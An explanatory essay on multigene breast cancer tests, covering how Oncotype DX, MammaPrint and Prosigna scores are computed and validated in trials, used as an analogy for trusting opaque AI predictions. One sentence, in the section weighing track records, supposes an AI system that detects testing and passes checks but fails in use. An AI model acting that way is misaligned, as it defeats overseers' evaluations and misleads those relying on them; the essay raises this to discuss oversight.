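# Trusting predictions no one can explain: what multigene cancer tests teach about overseeing AI

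## What does it mean to trust a prediction no one can explain?

A multigene test measures how active several genes are in a tumour sample and combines the measurements into one risk score. In early breast cancer, doctors use these tests after surgery to decide whether a patient needs chemotherapy. The decision is hard because chemotherapy lowers the risk of relapse for patients as a group, but many people with hormone-sensitive cancer, the most common type, may get little or no benefit and still suffer the side effects. The University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026) describes this worry among clinicians.

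Jenifer Wana had stage 1 breast cancer, and her oncologist ordered Oncotype DX, a 21-gene test that gives a score from 0 to 100. Wana scored 16, and the oncologist congratulated her because a score that low meant no chemotherapy. Wana later wrote an essay about it for the *New York Times*, which Advisory Board's *Do you need chemotherapy?* (2019) summarises. She found the score hard to accept. She had learned that chemotherapy would lower her chance of the cancer spreading to another part of her body by 1.6%. A second multigene test, MammaPrint, also pointed to no chemotherapy. She decided against the treatment, woke her husband in tears to say she wanted it after all, and then decided against it again. A friend with an even lower score had chosen chemotherapy.

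An oncologist in this position can tell a patient how earlier patients with similar scores fared, but cannot explain the mechanism by which the activity of those 21 genes predicts a relapse years later. Biologists do know much about what many such genes do in a cell. But Emmert-Streib, Manjang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Are There Limits in Explainability of Prognostic Biomarkers?* that the usual way of finding such gene sets establishes only an association with survival. They name Oncotype DX, MammaPrint and Prosigna, a 50-gene test, among the markers that people have nonetheless treated as biological insight. Wana was relying on an opaque predictor, meaning one whose outputs no one can explain, either because the computation is too complex to follow or because no one knows why its inputs predict the outcome.

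### Secrecy, complexity and missing mechanisms

People call a predictor a "black box" for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes the owner keeps the formula secret. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Secrecy of this sort is a decision, and a court can reverse it. Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, describes nH Predict, a tool that the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents. Some of the most useful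 facts did not require opening the tool at all. According to the lawsuit, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed ended in a reversal, while fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. (People with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal, so nine in ten is not the tool's error rate. It is still a reason to go and measure the error rate.)

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) and Cofone's essay both add technical illiteracy to the list, where somebody understands the system but the person it affects lacks the training to. This matters a great deal to a patient, but an expert adviser can fix it, so it differs from the problems that experts themselves face.

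Complexity is one reason no one can explain some predictions. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on examples. Anyone with the file can read any weight, but no one can take in how the weights work together. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) therefore describes them as open to inspection but not surveyable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of its learning, and points out that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns. Complexity is also a problem outside neural networks. Price (2015), in *Black-Box Medicine*, cites a method that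 used 5,000 genes to tell two types of lung tumour apart with very high accuracy, and no clinician can hold 5,000 readings in mind.

A missing mechanism is a separate matter, and the one that multigene tests illustrate best. An invented score might be three times the activity of gene A, plus twice that of gene B, minus that of gene C. The formula is public and easy to compute, and it may predict relapse very well while nobody knows why. Gene A might drive the cancer, it might just be active in any tumour that is growing fast for some other reason, or it might track the patient's age. Similarly, the philosopher Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, says that users of climate models do not always know which features account for the models' successes.

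*Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer* (Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that this happens with real gene scores. For each of 48 published gene sets, the study removed from the data the set's own genes and every gene known to share a biological process with them, then drew random sets from the remaining genes. Many of these random sets still sorted patients into groups with different outcomes. The paper calls a random set a "surrogate" if it separates the groups to a statistically significant degree. This is a weaker requirement than matching the original set's accuracy, so the result does not show that the published sets predict no better than random ones. But it does make a set's success at prediction poor evidence for any explanation of what its genes do.

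Neither publishing a secret formula nor replacing a complex formula with a simple one would narrow that gap. Sullivan (2022) makes a related argument that deep neural networks provide limited understanding mainly because there is too little evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than because the model is complex. Price defines black-box medicine by relationships that people cannot explicitly understand and sometimes cannot even state. People can state the relationship in a three-gene score without understanding it, but they usually can do neither for a large network trained on patient records. If a company sells the network, parts of it may also be a trade secret.

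### Checking a score against what happened

The alternative to explaining a predictor is outcome validation, which means comparing its outputs with what later happened in cases that were not used to build it. An invented example shows why those cases must be separate.

Suppose a hospital has stored tumours from 300 women and knows which of them relapsed within ten years. A statistician searches thousands of genes, settles on a formula that uses three of them, and picks a cut-off between "low" and "high". The formula will do well on those 300 women because the statistician chose it for doing so. With so many genes to search, many can appear linked to relapse by chance. One of the data sets that Manjang and colleagues analysed holds readings for 13,108 genes from 295 patients. If none of those genes had anything to do with relapse, a statistical test that wrongly passes one in twenty unrelated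 genes would still pass about 655 of them.

So the statistician freezes the formula and sends it to a second hospital, which has tumours from 500 women who had surgery long ago and no chemotherapy. Staff there score every tumour without knowing how the patient fared, then check the records. Of the 200 women with high scores, 48 (24%) relapsed, compared with 18 (6%) of the 300 with low scores. If the formula had been based on flukes, both groups would have relapsed at about the overall rate of 13%. Chance can produce some gap between any two groups, but it would almost never produce one this wide in a single test of a formula fixed in advance.

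The procedure didn't require anyone to know what the three genes do, and it would also have worked on a secret formula or a neural network with a billion weights. But the statistician has learned only how the score performs for women like those at the second hospital, when samples are prepared and patients are treated as they were there. Anyone who relies on the score elsewhere is assuming that the differences don't matter.

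### Forecasting the disease and forecasting the benefit of treatment

The invented score is prognostic, meaning that it forecasts the course of the disease, but Wana needed to know whether chemotherapy would help her. A score that forecasts who benefits from a treatment is treatment-predictive. Oncologists usually just say "predictive", which is confusing because a prognostic score also predicts something. The second hospital's records cannot show who benefits from chemotherapy, because nobody there had it. To find out, researchers need to compare treated and untreated patients at each level of the score, preferably with treatment assigned at random.

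They also have to decide what counts as an outcome. Overall survival counts only deaths. Survival without recurrence counts the return of the cancer or death, whichever comes first. OPTIMA, a large trial of Prosigna, used a measure of this sort to count the people who were alive and free of recurrence after five years. Recurrences come sooner than deaths, so a trial that counts them can report earlier. But a treatment could delay recurrence without lengthening anyone's life. Names and definitions also vary (relapse-free, disease-free and progression-free survival are all in use), so two percentages from different trials may not measure the same thing.

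To compare groups, researchers mostly report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate, at a given moment, at which the event strikes people whom it has not yet struck. Dividing one group's hazard by another's gives the hazard ratio, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 2 means twice the rate. Working with rates lets researchers use patients who joined late or moved away, each for as long as the follow-up lasted. If the ratio stays constant over time, then

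$S_1 = S_0^{HR}$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the shares of the two groups still free of the event. In the invented example 94% of low scorers and 76% of high scorers were free of relapse after ten years, which works out at a hazard ratio of about 4.4. (That is a little more than 24 divided by 6, because the high-score group runs down faster and has fewer people left to relapse.) A hazard ratio carries no information about how common the event is. Going from 1 relapse in 1,000 to 2 gives a ratio of about 2, and so does going from 20 in 100 to 36.

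This separates the two kinds of score more sharply. Suppose chemotherapy has a hazard ratio of two thirds for everybody. High scorers' relapses fall from 24 in 100 to about 17, and low scorers' from 6 to about 4. The score is then purely prognostic, because the treatment has the same relative effect at every score. Suppose instead that chemotherapy halves the hazard for high scorers and does nothing for low scorers. High scorers' relapses then fall from 24 in 100 to about 13, while low scorers' stay at 6, so the score is treatment-predictive as well.

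A purely prognostic score can be a good reason to skip chemotherapy. If only 6 women in 100 would relapse without chemotherapy, a treatment that prevents a third of relapses spares 2 of them, while all 100 go through the side effects. Wana's 1.6% looks like a difference of this kind, and her husband, a family doctor, made a similar argument to her. In practice, Oncotype DX both estimates the risk of recurrence and predicts benefit from chemotherapy. Wana's score of 16 fell between the two ranges given in FORCE's *Study*, a patient organisation's digest of trial results: 0 to 10, which goes with a very low risk of recurrence, and 31 and above (26 in some studies), which goes with a benefit from chemotherapy.

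### Answers that exceed human verification

People can often check a predictor's answer when they receive it. If software marks a fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the image. An AI system's output exceeds human verification when it may well be right but no expert can confirm this by inspection at the time of use. An output can be hard to produce without meeting this definition. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. The definition includes "at the time of use" because later events may show whether the output was right, but only after the decision has been made.

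Price describes a hypothetical algorithm that picks one drug over another for patients who smoke, have moderately high blood pressure and carry a particular set of linked variations in a dozen genes. A doctor can't tell from reading the recommendation that it is correct. Patients' later health could provide some evidence, but Price expects that clinical trials generally couldn't confirm relationships this intricate, so developers would need other forms of validation. If so, such an algorithm would lack the clinical trial evidence that multigene tests have had.

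Images of black holes are an even harder case. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes around the world so that they act as one instrument about as wide as the Earth, but the dishes are few, the data are sparse and noisy, and many very different images fit them equally well. Algorithms choose among those images using built-in assumptions. Astronomers cannot check the result by observing the black hole up close, and no later event will show which image was right, the way a relapse shows that a prognosis was wrong. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers could reasonably use opaque machine learning here, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. The problem they find is in the simulations that the machine learning depends on. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, physicists do not fully understand why their simulations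 of hot plasma succeed or fail, which limits how far anyone can rely on machine learning that uses them.

Multigene cancer tests gained acceptance because they predicted patients' outcomes, although there was no agreed explanation of why they worked. Is that kind of evidence enough to justify relying on a predictor no one can explain, and is it still enough when the predictor is an AI system whose answers people cannot verify?

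One argument for trusting a prediction no one can explain is that people rely on a predictor for its results, and a long run of correct predictions on new cases is direct evidence about those results. Doctors and scientists already trust tests and instruments on this basis. If doctors had waited for an explanation, they would have spent more years giving chemotherapy to patients who did not need it.

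The argument against trusting a predictor on its track record alone is that the record covers only the conditions that produced it. A predictor that relies on an accidental pattern, or an AI system that can tell when people are testing it, may pass every check and then fail in use. Unless people know why a predictor works, they can't tell in advance which changes in conditions will make it fail.

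## How do multigene tests turn a tumour sample into a treatment decision?

Oncotype DX, MammaPrint and Prosigna each turn a piece of the tumour into a number that a doctor compares with a cutoff. Oncotype DX's calculation is the easiest to follow because its developers published the formula. The way they built the test shows where they relied on biological knowledge and where they relied on statistics.

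### From a wax block to gene readings

After a biopsy or an operation, the hospital preserves the tumour in formalin and sets it in blocks of paraffin wax. A pathologist examines stained slices and picks the block that best represents the cancer. For *A population-based study of tumor gene expression and risk of breast cancer* (2006), Habel, Shak and colleagues ran Oncotype DX on stored tumours. Technicians cut three slices from each chosen block, each a hundredth of a millimetre thick. If more than half of the tissue was non-tumour and lay in a separate area, they removed it with a blade and used six slices.

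Trimming matters because healthy cells have active genes too. Lien, Ohnstad and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Preparation Approach Influences PAM50 Risk of Recurrence Score*, calculated Prosigna-style scores twice for 54 women, once from trimmed tissue in wax and once from frozen pieces that nobody had trimmed. Thirteen of the 54 landed in a different risk group, and for two of them the score from the untrimmed piece would have pointed towards chemotherapy. Samples with many normal cells tended to score lower. (The two sets also differed in how the laboratory preserved the tissue and measured the genes, so trimming may not explain every disagreement.)

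The laboratory then extracts RNA. A cell copies each active gene into messenger RNA, so the amount of a gene's RNA indicates how active the gene is. An enzyme copies the RNA into DNA, because the next step, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), works only on DNA. Each cycle of PCR roughly doubles the DNA, and a dye glows more brightly as the copies accumulate. The machine records the cycle at which the glow first stands out from the background. The more RNA a gene has, the earlier this happens, and halving the RNA delays it by about one cycle.

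That cycle number also depends on how much tissue went in and how well its RNA survived. To correct for this, the laboratory also measures five reference genes, whose activity should be about the same in every tumour. The developers' patent, *Expression profile algorithm and test for cancer prognosis* (Baker, Bryant and colleagues, 2009), gives an example in which the reference genes reach the threshold at cycle 31 on average and a gene called GRB7 reaches it at cycle 35, so GRB7's reading is 31 − 35 = −4. If the laboratory had used twice as much tissue, the two numbers would have been about 30 and 34, and the reading would still have been −4.

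The test then adds 10 to avoid negative numbers, so GRB7's reading is 6. Readings run from 0 to 15, and a rise of one unit means about twice as much RNA.

### How the developers chose the genes

Genomic Health, the company that created Oncotype DX, began with about 250 candidate genes drawn from published research, genetic databases, studies of cell pathways and earlier experiments that had measured many genes at once. According to a 2012 case study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the company measured these genes in stored tumours from 447 patients in three separate studies and kept 16 that predicted recurrence across all three. Using more genes did not make the predictions more robust, and using fewer made them less so. The five reference genes bring the total to 21.

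Testing a short list of genes and requiring studies to agree helps protect against flukes. If a gene unrelated to relapse had a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test in each of three independent studies, it would pass all three only once in 8,000 tries, so 250 such genes would probably produce no false finds. The company's selection was less mechanical than this, but it benefited in the same way.

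To build MammaPrint, researchers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute measured gene activity across the whole genome in 78 tumours and picked the 70 genes that best tracked early recurrence. Brase, Kronenwett and colleagues (2013), in *From High-Throughput Microarray-Based Screening to Clinical Application*, call this a purely statistical, "top-down" approach, and contrast it with Oncotype DX's "hypothesis-driven" choice of candidates. (Some of these authors worked for the maker of a competing test, EndoPredict.) The genes' biological roles played no part in the selection, but biologists could look them up afterwards. Johansson, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Clinical and molecular characteristics of estrogen receptor‐positive ultralow risk breast cancer tumors* that the genes more active in high-risk tumours have links to cell division, invasion, the spread of cancer and the growth of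 blood vessels.

Knowledge of mechanism played a considerable part in the design of Oncotype DX. Baker and colleagues required each gene both to correlate with recurrence and to have a role in tumours according to published research. They included CD68, for example, which marks immune cells called macrophages, partly because several studies had linked macrophages in tumours to a poor prognosis. Oncotype DX differs from MammaPrint only in degree, though. According to the National Academies, many but not all of the 16 genes in Oncotype DX already had a well-established association with prognosis, and the final choice among the candidates depended on how well they predicted.

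Under the patent, another gene may also replace any of the 16 if the two genes' activity correlates with a coefficient of at least 0.40 and the new gene's readings are rescaled. Baker and colleagues list 22 possible replacements just for the genes that reflect cell division. Companies write patents broadly to stop competitors from making trivial changes, so this is no evidence that a score using substitutes would predict as well. It does suggest that the developers valued a gene mainly as an indicator of what a group of genes was doing. That fits the finding by Manjang and colleagues that random sets of genes can often separate patients with good and bad outcomes.

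### The 21-gene formula

The developers sorted 13 of the 16 genes into four groups, according to what the genes do and which ones rise and fall together. The other three count individually. Habel and colleagues used the same calculation as the 2004 paper by Soonmyung Paik and colleagues that introduced the test:

| Term | How to calculate it | Weight | Points added to the final score per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
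| HER2 group | 0.9 × GRB7 + 0.1 × HER2; if below 8, use 8 | +0.47 | +9.4 |
| ER group | (0.8 × ER + 1.2 × PGR + BCL2 + SCUBE2) ÷ 4 | −0.34 | −6.8 |
| Proliferation group | (survivin + Ki-67 + MYBL2 + cyclin B1 + STK15) ÷ 5; if below 6.5, use 6.5 | +1.04 | +20.8 |
| Invasion group | (cathepsin L2 + stromelysin 3) ÷ 2 | +0.10 | +2.0 |
| CD68 | single reading | +0.05 | +1.0 |
| GSTM1 | single reading | −0.08 | −1.6 |
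| BAG1 | single reading | −0.07 | −1.4 |

HER2 is a receptor that drives cells to grow, ER and PGR are the receptors for the hormones oestrogen and progesterone, and proliferation means cell division. Multiplying each term by its weight and adding up the results gives the unscaled score:

$RS_U = 0.47 \times HER2_{group} - 0.34 \times ER_{group} + 1.04 \times Prolif_{group} + 0.10 \times Invasion_{group} + 0.05 \times CD68 - 0.08 \times GSTM1 - 0.07 \times BAG1$

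The last step stretches this onto a scale from 0 to 100:

$RS = 20 \times (RS_U - 6.7)$

Anything below 0 counts as 0, and anything above 100 counts as 100.

The signs of the weights agree with what biologists would expect. Fast division, growth signals and invasion go with a higher risk, and active hormone receptors go with a lower one. The developers got the sizes of the weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit a set of known outcomes. No theory of cancer would have predicted 1.04 for proliferation and 0.47 for HER2. The patent's preferred version has the same three large weights as the published test, but it gives 0.14 instead of 0.10 for invasion, and 0.11, 0.17 and 0.15 instead of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.07 for the three single genes.

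Even a group of genes with a large weight does little to separate patients if its reading hardly varies from one tumour to the next.

Later copies of the formula contain mistakes that matter to anyone checking a score. Bernhardt, Dasari and colleagues (2020), in *Discordance in 21-gene recurrence scores between paired breast cancer samples*, list only four proliferation genes, without STK15, and leave out the minimum values for the proliferation and HER2 groups. They also repeat an error from the original publication by applying the limits of 0 and 100 to the unscaled score. Under that rule, an unscaled score of 6.5 would give a final score of −4. Schildgen, Warm and colleagues (2019), in *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility*, found that one of the company's patents corrected this error and a later one reintroduced it.

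### A worked score

Take an invented tumour with a HER2 group value of 8, ER 9, proliferation 6.5, invasion 8, CD68 8, GSTM1 7 and BAG1 8. The unscaled score is

$3.76 - 3.06 + 6.76 + 0.80 + 0.40 - 0.56 - 0.56 = 7.54$

and the final score is 20 × (7.54 − 6.7) = 16.8, or about 17.

By the test's original cutoffs, a score below 18 means low risk, 18 to 30 intermediate risk, and 31 or more high risk. A woman with a score of 17 would typically have had hormone treatment without chemotherapy. If her four ER-group genes had each produced a quarter as much RNA, her ER group value would have been 7 instead of 9, because each halving lowers it by 1. Her score would then have been 13.6 points higher, at about 30. This is the top of the intermediate range, where the case for chemotherapy was much less clear.

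Developers choose the cutoffs, which biology does not determine. Baker and colleagues explain that developers can set them to match the risks doctors care about. For example, oncologists may want to avoid treating women with less than a 10% risk of recurrence within ten years. Doctors who would treat at a lower risk would need a lower cutoff, and researchers did move the cutoffs in later trials. Scores close to a cutoff also deserve some caution. When the test's developers compared several tumour blocks from each of 20 patients, scores from the same patient had a standard deviation of 3 points, so a 17 and an 18 are practically the same result even though they fall into different categories.

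Raising the invented tumour's proliferation value from 6.5 to 7.5 adds about 21 points to its score and moves it from low risk to high. An increase from 5 to 6.5 changes nothing, because the formula replaces any value below 6.5 with 6.5. Without this floor, this tumour would have a final score of 0 instead of 17 at a proliferation value of 5.

Schildgen and colleagues complain that the published rules contain no detailed explanation for the floors of 6.5 for proliferation and 8 for the HER2 group. They also couldn't find a paper that the original study had promised on how the developers derived the formula. The patent briefly explains that these two groups do not have a straight-line relationship with the risk of recurrence. (Its floors are −3.5 and −2, which become 6.5 and 8 after adding 10.) The National Academies name the method behind this, martingale residual analysis. It compares the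 recurrences that patients had with the number a model predicted, and plots the difference against a gene group's reading. A bend in the plot means that the group's relationship with risk is not a straight line.

So the floors probably reflect a pattern in the training data, where below a certain level of cell division, less division no longer went with less risk. This justifies the floors statistically but doesn't explain the pattern. Perhaps very slow-growing tumours relapse for reasons unrelated to their growth, or perhaps PCR measures scarce RNA poorly. If the problem is PCR, a better measuring method might make the floors unnecessary, but someone who knew only the formula couldn't tell.

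### How MammaPrint and Prosigna produce a score

MammaPrint measures the activity of its 70 genes with a microarray, a chip covered in short pieces of DNA that each capture the RNA of one gene. The laboratory corrects the readings with 465 normalisation genes, while Oncotype DX uses five. In the original research version, the score was the correlation between the tumour's 70 readings and the average readings from patients whose cancer had not spread, so a closer match gave a higher score. According to Johansson and colleagues, an index below 0 now means high risk, above 0 means low risk, and 0.355 or more means "ultralow" risk. On Oncotype DX, by contrast, a higher score means higher risk.

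Prosigna also works by resemblance, but it compares the tumour with several types of breast cancer. In 2000, researchers grouped tumours by their patterns of gene activity, without using the patients' outcomes, and found several distinct types. Prosigna counts RNA molecules from 50 genes and works out how closely the tumour matches four of these types. Lien and colleagues used a research version of the formula whose scores closely followed the commercial ones:

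$ROR = 54.77 \times (-0.0067 \times Basal + 0.4317 \times HER2 - 0.3172 \times LumA + 0.4894 \times LumB + 0.1981 \times Prolif + 0.1133 \times T + 0.8826)$

Here $Basal$, $HER2$, $LumA$ and $LumB$ are the correlations with the basal-like, HER2-enriched, luminal A and luminal B types. $Prolif$ is the average activity of 18 genes linked to cell division, and $T$ is 1 for a tumour larger than 2 centimetres and 0 otherwise. Size can therefore add about 6 points. The cutoffs depend on whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. With a score of 50, a woman with no affected nodes is at intermediate risk, while a woman with one to three is at high risk. A woman with four or more is at high risk whatever her score.

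The first weight in this formula shows why weights should not be read as causes. Basal-like tumours are aggressive and have a poor prognosis, as Bernhardt, Dasari and colleagues (2016) explain in *Hormonal Modulation of Breast Cancer Gene Expression*. Yet this weight lowers the score very slightly when a tumour resembles them, probably because such tumours also divide fast and look nothing like luminal A, so the other terms already account for the danger.

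### What stays unexplained when the formula is public

Anyone with the 16 readings can recompute an Oncotype DX score by hand, but the company's report gives patients and their doctors individual values for only three genes, ER, PGR and HER2. According to the National Academies, the detailed data behind the formula were not public either.

Schildgen and colleagues, at a hospital in Cologne, tried to build their own version of the test with a commercial PCR kit. They ran it on tumours from 32 patients whose official scores they knew, and found no correlation between the two sets of scores. They sent two of the tumours back to the company under false identities, and the company returned the same scores as before, 4 and 28. The hospital's version gave 81 and 76. The researchers blame gaps and contradictions in the published instructions. For example, some documents subtract the reference genes'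 cycle number from the test gene's, and others do the reverse. The hospital's version was probably also partly at fault. Its kit found no oestrogen receptor (ER) RNA in more than a quarter of the tumours, although all of them had tested positive for the receptor protein, and a low ER reading raises the score.

Disclosure would fix most of these problems, but a deep neural network would still be hard to follow because the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others. In the 21-gene formula, by contrast, doubling the RNA of all four ER-group genes lowers every patient's score by 6.8 points, unless the score is already at one end of the scale. An oncologist could go through the whole calculation with a patient in a few minutes.

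Neither of them would learn from it why women with that score relapse as rarely as they do. For example, the ER group's minus sign might mean that tumours with active hormone receptors are milder by nature. But most of the women whose outcomes shaped the formula had taken tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the oestrogen receptor, so it might instead mean that the drug works better on such tumours. The regression would have produced a minus sign in either case. *The Health Outcome*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention summary of the 2004 study, lists as a limitation that nobody knew whether the genes tracked the natural course of the disease, the response to tamoxifen, or both. Habel and colleagues later found that the score was also associated with deaths among women with ER-positive cancer who had not taken tamoxifen, so response to the drug cannot be the whole explanation.

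## What evidence won the tests acceptance?

Doctors adopted multigene tests without settling questions like the one about the oestrogen-receptor genes. They looked at how patients with a given score had fared, and later at whether patients fared as well when the score decided their treatment. *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) proposed rules for judging such evidence, which the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) later adapted for a guideline. Paik had led the 2004 study of Oncotype DX, so the rules partly covered a kind of evidence that Paik had already published.

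### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

Simon and colleagues borrow from genetics a distinction between three things people may mean when they call a test valid. The three meanings come in order, and a test that fails on one is unlikely to succeed on the next.

Analytical validity means that a test measures what it is meant to measure and gives the same result when repeated on the same sample. The Cologne hospital got a little evidence of this when it sent two tumours back under false identities and received the same scores. But a laboratory could measure 21 genes perfectly and still combine them into a score unrelated to cancer.

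Clinical validity means that the score is associated with the outcome it is meant to predict, so that high scorers relapse more often than low scorers. Such an association may still be useless to a doctor. A score that separated women with tiny tumours from women whose cancer had already spread widely would be strongly associated with survival, but oncologists would treat those two groups differently without it. Simon and colleagues complain that most studies of prognostic markers have a similar defect, because the researchers did not choose patients facing a particular decision that the marker could inform.

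A test has clinical utility if using its score to guide decisions helps patients do better, or lets them have less treatment without doing worse. For this, the score must be able to change a decision, and the difference between high and low scorers must be big enough for people to accept different treatments. How big it must be is a matter of judgement. Wana's friend, for example, had a lower score than Wana and still chose chemotherapy. Even good evidence of utility applies only to patients like those in the study who receive the treatments used at the time.

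A test can reach the top of this ladder without anyone knowing its mechanism.

### Stored tumours from finished trials

A randomised trial is the best way to show clinical utility, but it is slow. Simon and colleagues expected the trials of Oncotype DX and MammaPrint then under way to need many thousands of patients and nearly a decade each, by which time the tests might be obsolete. They therefore recommended running new tests on the tumour samples that many finished drug trials had stored. If a trial had assigned chemotherapy at random and followed everyone for ten years, researchers could get ten years of results almost at once.

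The danger is that the outcomes are already in the records, so an analyst could try one cutoff after another until something worked. Simon and colleagues set four conditions to prevent this:

1. Samples must be available from enough of the trial's patients, preferably at least two thirds, and those patients must resemble the rest.
2. The developers must have shown that the test gives the same results on stored tissue as it would on fresh samples, and laboratory staff must not know how the patients fared.
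3. The researchers must finish a written analysis plan before they test any sample. The plan must cover a single locked test, with its formula, weights and cutoffs already fixed.
4. Samples from at least one other, similar trial must give the same result.

The fourth condition is needed because a careful study can still be wrong. Daniel Hayes, one of the three authors, had tested nearly 1,500 stored samples from a randomised trial and found that a large group of breast cancer patients did not appear to benefit from the drug paclitaxel. Samples from a second trial did not confirm this finding. In bowel cancer, by contrast, stored samples from several randomised trials consistently showed that two drugs do not help patients whose tumours have a mutated KRAS gene. On the scale Simon and colleagues proposed, two studies of stored samples with matching results can provide the highest level of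 evidence, as can a trial designed for the test.

Stored samples have one advantage over records from ordinary practice. They came from women whose treatment ended before the test existed, so the score could not have influenced their care. Once doctors use a test, they give chemotherapy to patients with high scores, which prevents some of the predicted relapses and makes the score look less accurate than it was. Doctors might also look less hard for recurrences in patients with low scores, which would make the score look more accurate than it was.

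Paik's 2004 study used this approach on samples from women in a trial called NSABP B-14 whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and who had taken tamoxifen without chemotherapy. According to Bou Zerdan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic Assays in Node Positive Breast Cancer Patients*, the laboratory got results from 668 of 675 tumours. The score put 51% of the women at low risk, 22% at intermediate risk and 27% at high risk. Within ten years the cancer had come back in a distant part of the body in 6.8%, 14.3% and 30.5% of these groups respectively.

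This was strong evidence of clinical validity. To find out who benefits from chemotherapy, Paik and colleagues used another trial, NSABP B-20, which had randomly assigned women to tamoxifen with or without chemotherapy. Among women with scores of 31 or more, chemotherapy lowered the ten-year risk of distant recurrence by 27.6 percentage points, to about a quarter of the risk without it. Among women with scores below 18, the risk was 1.1 points higher with chemotherapy, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. The results for scores in between were inconclusive.

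These results suggested that the score was treatment-predictive as well as prognostic, but the B-20 study had two weaknesses. It covered 651 of the trial's 2,306 patients, or 28%, well short of the two thirds that Simon and colleagues later recommended. And the women in B-20 who took tamoxifen alone had been among the 447 patients whose tumours were used to develop the formula. That overlap probably made high scorers who went without chemotherapy look worse than they should have, and so exaggerated its benefit. Stored samples from another trial, SWOG 8814, provided some confirmation. Among its patients, whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, chemotherapy again helped those with high scores but not those with low ones.

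### Trials in which the score decided the treatment

TAILORx tested Oncotype DX prospectively in women with hormone-sensitive cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. *What Is Known about Breast Cancer in Young Women?* gives their number as 10,273. All of them took hormone treatment. *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures* explains that women with scores below 11 had no chemotherapy, those with scores above 25 were advised to have it, and those with scores from 11 to 25 were randomly assigned to have it or not. The researchers set this range lower than the test's original intermediate range to reduce the risk of undertreating anyone.

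Wana's score of 16 falls in the range where TAILORx randomly assigned women to hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy. After nine years, 94.5% of those on hormone treatment alone were free of distant recurrence, compared with 95.0% of those who also had chemotherapy. Bou Zerdan and colleagues put overall survival at 93.9% without chemotherapy and 93.8% with it. Months of chemotherapy are hard to justify for a difference of half a point, although some younger women did seem to benefit.

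The MINDACT trial, reported in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2016), tested MammaPrint in cases where the genes and the usual clinical signs indicated different risks. The researchers gave each of 6,693 women a genomic risk from MammaPrint and a clinical risk from a modified version of Adjuvant! Online, a program that uses ordinary facts about the patient and the tumour. If both risks were low, the woman had no chemotherapy, and if both were high, she had it. If they differed, the researchers chose at random which one would determine her treatment.

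The most important group was the 1,550 women at high clinical risk and low genomic risk, whose doctors would ordinarily have recommended chemotherapy. Of those who went without it, 94.7% were alive and free of distant metastasis after five years, 1.5 percentage points fewer than among similar women who had it. The researchers had decided in advance that the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, should not extend below 92%. It ran from 92.5% to 96.2%, so the trial met that criterion.

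This goal was a minimum for the untreated women, so a trial could meet it even if chemotherapy did some good. The interval extends about two points on either side of 94.7%, so a gap of 1.5 points could be chance or a small benefit from chemotherapy. The paper concludes cautiously that about 46% of women at high clinical risk "might not require chemotherapy".

The RxPONDER trial tested Oncotype DX in women with cancer in one to three lymph nodes. It randomised those with scores of 25 or less to hormone treatment with or without chemotherapy. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, a systematic review, reports that 95.8% of postmenopausal women were free of distant recurrence after five years with chemotherapy and 96.6% without it, so chemotherapy brought no benefit. Among premenopausal women, the figures were 96.3% with chemotherapy and 93.9% without it,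 a statistically significant benefit. A low score alone therefore did not justify skipping chemotherapy.

The same review reports that between scores of 0 and 25, the score made no detectable difference to how much chemotherapy helped. This limits the trials as evidence that the score is treatment-predictive. TAILORx recommended chemotherapy to everyone above 25, and RxPONDER did not randomise these women. The evidence that chemotherapy works much better at high scores therefore still comes mostly from stored samples. Bou Zerdan and colleagues report that a panel of breast cancer specialists acknowledged having no prospective data to support chemotherapy for scores of 26 to 30, although it was the standard of care. Testing this would mean withholding chemotherapy from women whom doctors believe it helps, and few would think that ethical.

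### OPTIMA and the meaning of "not inferior"

Robert Stein of University College London Hospitals presented the first results of OPTIMA, the Prosigna trial, in May 2026. The trial enrolled 4,429 people aged 40 or over with hormone-sensitive cancer. Most had cancer in their lymph nodes, and all would normally have had chemotherapy. Half were randomly assigned to chemotherapy followed by hormone treatment. In the other half, people with a Prosigna score above 60 had the same treatment, and those with 60 or less had hormone treatment alone. The scores were not disclosed, and patients who had chemotherapy did not know which half they were in.

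The cutoff of 60 applied even to women with four or more affected nodes, whom Prosigna's commercial cutoffs always put at high risk. The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* quotes Stein as reasoning that the number of affected nodes would not change how low-scoring tumours respond to chemotherapy. A woman may have a considerable risk of relapse that chemotherapy would do little to reduce.

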